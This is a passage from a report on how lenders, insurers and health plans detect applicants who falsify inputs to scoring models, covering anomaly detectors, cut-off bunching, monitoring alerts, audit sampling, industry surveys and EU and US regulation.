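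Both detectors compared an altered row with genuine rows in the class the model had assigned to it. A lender using this approach would compare an approved application with other approved applications, because an income that is normal among applicants overall may be unusual among approved applicants with similar debts.

The isolation forest caught every row altered by one attack in data about hateful Twitter users. The autoencoder caught half, all from one of the two classes. Both had false-alarm rates below 5%. A lender's detector with the same fault might catch every change that turned an approval into a refusal and miss every change that helped an applicant, while its overall detection rate was still 50%.

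How much an attack stands out also depends on its method. On the Twitter data, attacks that repeatedly queried the model changed about 103 features, while attacks prepared on a stand-in model changed about seven. *TabAttackBench* (2025) found that attacks that limit only the largest change to any feature produced rows far from the normal data, while attacks that limit the overall distance from the original row tended to produce more ordinary ones. An applicant who changes only their income, from $50,000 to $57,500, would probably stand out less than either kind of row.

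### Bunching just past the cut-off

A lie that looks normal in one application can still show up as a pattern across many. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a default probability below 40%. In the past, about 1,000 applications a month scored between 39% and 40%, and about 1,000 between 40% and 41%. This month, 1,150 scored in the band just below the cut-off and 850 in the band just above it. If each of these 2,000 applications were equally likely to fall on either side, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

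The count suggests that about 150 applicants have crossed the cutoff, but doesn't identify them. Some may have honestly asked for a smaller loan to qualify. The lender can recalculate the scores using only bureau data. If the bunching disappears, the answers on the form probably caused it, and the lender can look at which answers changed.

Applicants who overstate their income by a wide margin won't cluster at the cut-off, so the lender should also look for clusters at round incomes, as Garmaise did with reported assets.

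### Edited applications and abandoned quotes

The lender has more evidence when it can link several applications. Someone who states an income of $50,000 at 9:00, $54,000 at 9:04 and $57,500 at 9:07 would trigger the payroll check suggested earlier for anyone who changes their income. The lender should keep every version, because the final application looks unremarkable on its own.

Monitoring should also compare applications from different people. Twelve applicants with the same phone number, bank account or device need a closer look, as do twelve whose answers match almost word for word. A match may be innocent, since families share phones and a large employer may pay hundreds of people the same wage.

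Abandoned quotes can indicate data theft. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New York State Department of Financial Services Warns of New Fraudulent Campaign* summarises an alert the regulator issued in February 2021, after the first thefts from insurers' quote tools. The regulator advised companies to watch for an unusual number of abandoned quotes in a short time, and for visitors who leave as soon as private data appears.

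The second signal can be much clearer. Suppose 1,200 of an insurer's 2,000 daily visitors normally abandon their quotes, 20 of them within seconds of seeing prefilled data. A thief who makes 150 requests raises total abandonments from 1,200 to 1,350, which could be mistaken for a slow sales day, but also raises the number who leave at the prefilled page from 20 to 170.

Neither signal would catch a thief who completed each quote or used an API, which has no page to leave. Insurers therefore also need to count how many different people's records each account or connection looks up.

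### Nubank's alerts

Almeida, writing for Nubank, recommends monitoring a model's inputs and the decisions that follow. Averages can hide problems. For example, if 2% of applicants overstate their income by $40,000, the average rises by only $800, but the 99th percentile may jump. Almeida suggests tracking the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and plotting customer groups separately. The lender could track these percentiles for each broker. It should monitor the original answers as well as the features calculated from them, since the calculation can hide a change.

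Monitoring extreme percentiles won't reveal small lies in the middle of the range, which is one reason to monitor decisions too. Almeida gives the example of a fictitious car insurer whose claim approvals suddenly rise while its average score barely moves. If many claims are already close to the cut-off, a change of a few points is enough to alter those decisions.

One suggested alert goes off when the rate of refused card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the rate a week earlier. This suits a large bank, because with 10,000 decisions in six hours, chance alone would almost never set it off. If a small lender makes 100 decisions in that time and usually refuses 40, chance would set it off about one time in ten. The small lender should compare whole weeks instead, although it will then notice attacks later.

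When an alert proves genuine, Almeida suggests switches that staff can change without releasing new software. Staff can use them to make the cut-off stricter, replace a suspect answer with a neutral value, change to a backup model that doesn't use that answer, or stop automatic decisions. The lender should test the backup model beforehand and measure how many good applicants it refuses.

Almeida considers frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale, because past attacks become training data. In interviews for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, one bank reported updating its behavioural models every month. Another interviewee said customers could raise their credit limits by using their accounts more, so the lender added other measures, such as what the borrower could afford.

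These accounts describe what lenders do, but not how well it works. Almeida's charts are illustrations, and no lender or insurer appears to have published what share of manipulated applications its monitoring catches.

### Why outcomes come late

Retraining helps only if the lender knows which applications were bad. Solozobov puts the wait for this information at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where a loan may have to run its full term before the outcome is known. A lender that retrains every month is therefore still learning mostly from older loans.

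A fraud ring that never meant to repay will probably miss the first payment, while someone who overstated their income by 10% may pay for a year before getting into difficulty. The lender should therefore track missed first payments separately from later ones.

A default doesn't prove that anyone lied. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that default on a granted loan is only a proxy for credit risk, and warns against relying on a single measure. If every group's default rate rose by half, ROC AUC could stay the same because the model still ranked borrowers as well as before, while the lender lost money on loans near the cut-off.

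A lender gets no repayment data on applicants it refuses. If the model learns to overestimate the risk of lending to freelancers, the lender stops lending to them and never sees that they would have repaid. To detect such errors, it could approve a random sample of applicants just outside the cut-off. At the earlier example's expected loss of $500 per loan, 100 of these loans would cost about $50,000.

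Decision rates don't reveal this kind of error either. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a fraud model that began refusing transactions partly because of a customer characteristic unrelated to fraud. The overall refusal rate stayed at 12.5%. A monitor that used confirmed fraud cases raised an alert after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions, but in practice those cases would take weeks to arrive. A broader measure of the cost of bad decisions rose by only 3% and never triggered an alert.

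### Why only one flag in six is right

Suppose the lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 500 contain false answers. Its detector flags 80% of those 500 and 2% of the honest applications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 2,390 flags, about one in six, are correct. The detector rarely flags an honest applicant, but honest applicants outnumber dishonest ones 199 to 1.

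When fraud is rarer, an even smaller share of alerts is correct. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) describes a set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. At that rate, about one in 15 alerts from the same detector would be correct.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more manipulated applications. If it caught 60% of manipulated applications and flagged only 0.2% of honest ones, it would flag 300 manipulated applications and 199 honest ones. About three in five flags would be correct, but the lender would miss 200 manipulated applications instead of 100.

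The best threshold depends on what the lender does with flagged applications. Suppose it would approve all 2,390 of them without the flag, losing an average of $500 on each manipulated one and earning $300 on each honest one. A payroll check costs $20 and exposes every lie, but a tenth of honest applicants withdraw when asked for one.

| Response to a flag | Losses avoided | Honest business lost | Cost of checks | Net result |
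|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the application | $200,000 | $597,000 | $0 | −$397,000 |
| Check the income | $200,000 | $59,700 | $47,800 | +$92,500 |

Refusing every applicant the detector flags would be worse for this lender than having no detector. Checking flagged applicants is worthwhile, even though five in six checks find nothing wrong.

### Random audits of unflagged applications

The lender can count the lies it finds in flagged applications, but not those it missed in the rest. To estimate how many it missed, it has to pick unflagged applications at random and check them fully, for example by asking for bank statements and calling the employer. The reviewers should also receive some flagged applications, without being told which ones were flagged, so that suspicion doesn't affect their judgement.

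A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how many lies the detector missed. If the lender audits 2,000 of the 97,610 unflagged applications, it should expect to find about two lies. It would then estimate that the detector missed 98 in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 350. The detector's catch rate could therefore be as low as 53% or as high as 97%.

An audit of 20,000 that found 20 lies would narrow the range to about 73% to 87%. At $20 each, those checks would cost $400,000, more than the detector saves. A lender could instead run a small audit every month and combine the results, provided the detector and the applicants haven't changed much.

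The lender could also check more of the applications where lies seem likely, such as small loans just inside the cut-off. It must still choose applications at random within each group and weight the results. If it checks one in ten applications near the cut-off and one in 200 elsewhere, each lie it finds represents about ten in the first group and about 200 in the second. Leaving out the low-risk group would save money, but the lender would never discover a new kind of fraud there.

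Audits can find manipulation that the model and the detector both miss, because they use evidence that neither receives. Like any other check, though, an audit can be fooled. If the reviewer accepts a forged bank statement, the application is recorded as honest.

### What should happen to a flagged applicant

A flag should lead to a request for evidence that an honest person can provide. The lender could pause the automatic approval, ask for a recent payslip or permission to query a payroll service, and give a date for the decision. Someone paid in cash or by several clients needs another way to prove their income, such as bank statements or a tax return.

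In the message, the lender can name the fact in doubt without revealing what raised the flag. For example, the lender can write "Please confirm your income", which is enough for an honest applicant. Adding that the applicant changed their income twice in ten minutes would help a fraudster avoid the rule next time. Almeida also suggests delaying some decisions for a few hours to slow trial and error. The lender should do this sparingly, because a delay is hard on someone whose car has broken down.

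If the documents support the application, the lender should clear the flag and decide as usual, without lowering the score or leaving a note that makes the next application look suspicious. If the stated figure is wrong, a person should look at the size of the error and ask for an explanation before calling it fraud. The lender should send a fraud marker to other lenders only after that review, because a mistaken marker could lead them to refuse the applicant loans.

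The usual response in the image experiments is to close the account, which suits an invented identity better than a real borrower. While investigating a broker, the lender could require verified income on every new application the broker submits, so that honest clients can still get loans.

The lender also needs to know which applicants its detector wrongly flags. If it flags 2% of all honest applicants but 8% of honest freelancers, it wrongly flags freelancers at four times the average rate. *Risk, Data, Alignment* warns that as Kenyan lenders design for expected manipulation, they come to treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious and collect more data about borrowers. Someone who changes phones, moves money between accounts or shares a device with a relative may be doing nothing unusual.

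Unconfirmed flags should not become training data. With five wrong flags for each right one, a model trained to treat every flag as fraud would learn mostly from the detector's mistakes. It might then refuse the same honest people without any flag for a reviewer to check.

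## What surveys and regulations say about testing in practice

Nobody appears to have published the share of lenders, insurers or health plans that test their scoring models against false or altered applications. Existing surveys cover related questions, such as whether a company secures its AI or worries about attacks. Regulators could close the gap by requiring such tests, but most of their rules call for ordinary validation, general security or human review.

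### Interviews and surveys from 2020 onwards

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, only three said they secured their machine learning systems. Six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing emails.

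The sample had only two banks and five healthcare organisations, so it is weak evidence about lending or prior authorisation. The question was also broad, because a company might "secure" a model with passwords and never test it, or test it and still feel insecure. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most and two chose adversarial examples, which is almost the opposite of the invented lender's ranking. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many respondents remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages.

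In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with AI, about seven of them in finance and insurance. Of the respondents, 17.3% had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but the question was broad enough that some answers were about botnets and stolen computing power. Only five people (3.6%) described an attack on a model. Three of these attacks were evasion, but in two of them the respondents doubted that anyone had meant to fool the model. In the third, job seekers spammed a system to improve their strategy, which resembles what could happen with loan applications.

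The questionnaire also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A survey that measures concern will therefore pick up some worry about threats that don't exist.

Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Several people they approached declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to their work. Both facts suggest that the participants were more interested in attacks than people in the industry as a whole.

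*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners that asked what outsiders could access. Companies generally either let outsiders query the model and see its outputs or gave them no access. The paper concludes that attacks in academic research often assume more queries than companies allow. A lender could have given either answer about access, because an applicant supplies only some of the inputs and may see a decision but no score.

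Newer academic work offers less evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference. Respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on models. The sample is too small to show how common any practice is.

### What financial firms reported in 2026

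The newest survey of the financial sector is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of how British financial firms treat customers. The results came out on October 26. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms reported stronger controls before launching a system than afterwards. Many required human approval and a review before launch, but far fewer reported continuous monitoring, periodic reviews or tests for data leakage. Leakage tests are the closest of these to adversarial testing, but they look for exposed information, so a model could pass one and still approve any applicant who made up $1,000 of income.

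Firms also knew much less about models they had bought. For systems they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important systems. A lender can test a model it doesn't understand, since a search such as MOEVA needs only the model's scores. But the lender needs the supplier's permission to send thousands of altered applications, so it has reason to negotiate audit rights before signing.

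The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, 2026), and firms with weak controls had less reason to take part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, and that the respondents and questions had changed since 2024. Generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems, so an average across all systems may describe chatbots better than credit-scoring models.

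A global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance is even harder to apply to lenders. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says that 48% of respondents called adversarial AI a top concern. "Adversarial AI" could refer to criminals using AI to break into computers, and concern is not evidence of testing. According to Burges Salmon, only 149 of the 628 organisations in the sample were established financial firms, while 146 were AI vendors and 130 were central banks and regulators.

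Security staff elsewhere seem to rely on tools they already have. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who protected AI most often with general-purpose security tools and least often with products made specifically for AI. General-purpose tools can't check whether an applicant's stated income is true.

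British regulators have also gathered accounts directly from firms. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers expected that they could not sustain their traditional way of validating models as generative AI spread, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice, published in October, include launching automated customer journeys without sufficient testing. Neither regulator counted how many firms had these problems.

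### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring adversarial tests of scoring models. Its strictest general duties apply to the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Car insurance isn't on the list, so these duties would not apply to a European version of the quoting tools attacked in New York.

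Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test. The term "adversarial testing" appears in Article 55, which applies to the most powerful general-purpose AI models. A lender that doesn't test its model on some altered applications might still struggle to show that its measures work.

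It is less clear whether Article 15 covers ordinary lying by applicants. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a loan applicant is authorised to fill in the form. But its list of attacks also includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could cover an invented income. A cautious lender would test for false applications as well as attacks by third parties.

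These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation was published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For stand-alone systems, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope (2026), an association of European leasing companies. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers credit assessment.

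Even then, most credit and insurance models won't need an outside inspection before launch, because the Act lets their developers assess compliance themselves. Banks and insurers in the EU already have to test their computer systems under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It covers general security, including penetration tests at selected firms, but has no rules specific to scoring models.

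### American guidance for banks and insurers

On April 17, 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management and withdrew the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for banks to test a model before using it and to have independent experts challenge it. Its examples include testing the model on data from outside the training sample or from a later period. These tests measure how well a model predicts outcomes for applications already submitted, but they don't involve searching for false answers that would win approval.

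The guidance does mention a critical assessment of data quality and inputs. An examiner could use that provision to ask what happens when applicants overstate an income nobody verifies. But the examiner couldn't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, which sets no enforceable standards. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. The invented online lender isn't a bank, so it would have to follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires either continuous monitoring or a yearly penetration test plus vulnerability scans every six months. The 2018 test at GEICO shows that such testing can miss a risk, because the testers never considered the personal data that attackers later stole.

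The main text for insurers is a model bulletin on AI that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, adopted in December 2023. It takes effect only in states that issue their own version, as more than 20 have. Insurers must have a written programme for managing AI, which should cover validation, changes in model performance over time and unauthorised access to the models, but the bulletin doesn't mention adversarial testing by name.

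The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, which state regulators began piloting in 2026. It gives them standard questions about how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, and which models and data carry the most risk. The tool adds no requirement to test, but a regulator who sees that a high-risk model relies on unverified answers could ask what the insurer has done about it.

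New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on AI and cybersecurity in October 2024. It adds no requirements beyond those in the state's cybersecurity regulation, which include a risk assessment and a yearly penetration test. Most of the guidance concerns criminals who use AI, for instance to imitate an executive's voice. But it also suggests that companies watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract personal data. A lender could use the same monitoring to look for attempts to copy its model.

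### Human review of medical refusals

Some states limit the role of AI in prior authorisation. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional must make that decision. Texas has had a similar ban since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each refusal on those grounds.

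These laws protect patients from wrongful refusal. They do not require health plans to test their software with false requests, or stop software from approving requests by itself. A health plan that automatically approved every request with an invented diagnosis would lose money to fraud but still comply with the limits on AI refusals.

State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, an arrangement that covers many Americans. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which separately require a suitable clinician to review a refusal made on medical grounds.

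### What an examiner could ask to see

| Text | What it asks for | Evidence an examiner could request |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Measures against named attacks, with no named test | Signed and dated test reports, security measures, the data used for testing |
| US bank model guidance | General testing and monitoring, not binding | List of models, validation reports, checks on vendors' models |
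| NAIC bulletin | General testing and security | Written AI programme, validation results, contracts with vendors |
| New York AI and cybersecurity guidance | General security | Risk assessment, penetration test report, access records |
| State limits on AI refusals | Human review | Reviewers' credentials and decisions; in California and Texas, the software itself |

A company could have most of these documents without ever having tested how the model responds to an altered application. Examiners would learn more if they also asked how many refusals became approvals when testers raised the stated income, how many attempts testers made before anyone noticed, and what the company changed as a result.

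Raff and colleagues argue that checks outside the model are often cheaper than making the model itself robust. If they are right, requiring every company to build a robust model would be a mistake. They distinguish robustness from security, which includes how a company maintains, validates and deploys a model. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows for outside checks because it calls for measures appropriate to the circumstances. If a lender's test showed that an applicant could win approval with a false income, the lender might satisfy an examiner by adding a payroll check and repeating the test.

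### Explaining a refusal without helping a liar

Someone who is refused a loan needs to know why. The reason may be a mistake in their credit report, something they can change before applying again, or the first sign of discrimination. An applicant who is told only that their score was too low can't tell which.

Firms want to withhold some of that information because models cost money to build and vendors often treat them as trade secrets. Firms also fear that applicants will use an explanation to lie more effectively. In the Nairobi experiment, showing people the whole formula increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%, which gives that fear some support. However, a list of reasons reveals much less than a formula.

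In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender can therefore comply without disclosing the scoring model's weights or cut-offs.

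European law can require more. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had led a phone company to refuse a woman a contract. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, but not necessarily to the algorithm. It suggested that a firm might explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. If the firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

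That kind of explanation is close to a counterfactual, which can reveal more about a model than a list of reasons. Lenders still have a strong reason to give it when applicants must make a real change, such as paying off a credit card, to get a better decision. If simply entering a higher income would improve the decision, the lender isn't verifying income adequately, and withholding the explanation would only delay the problem.

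Regulators want explanations for applicants and fuller access for themselves. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand documentation and test data but must keep trade secrets confidential. New York's insurance regulator told insurers in 2024 that they couldn't use a vendor's proprietary algorithm as an excuse for giving a vague reason for an unfavourable decision. An insurer that buys a model therefore has to make sure the contract requires the vendor to supply reasons specific enough to give applicants.

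Medicare Advantage plans must publish any coverage criteria they write themselves. Since January 2026, plans covered by the federal prior authorisation rule have also had to give a specific reason for each refusal. Published criteria help clinics willing to lie as well as honest ones, but a plan can keep secret how it chooses which records to check.
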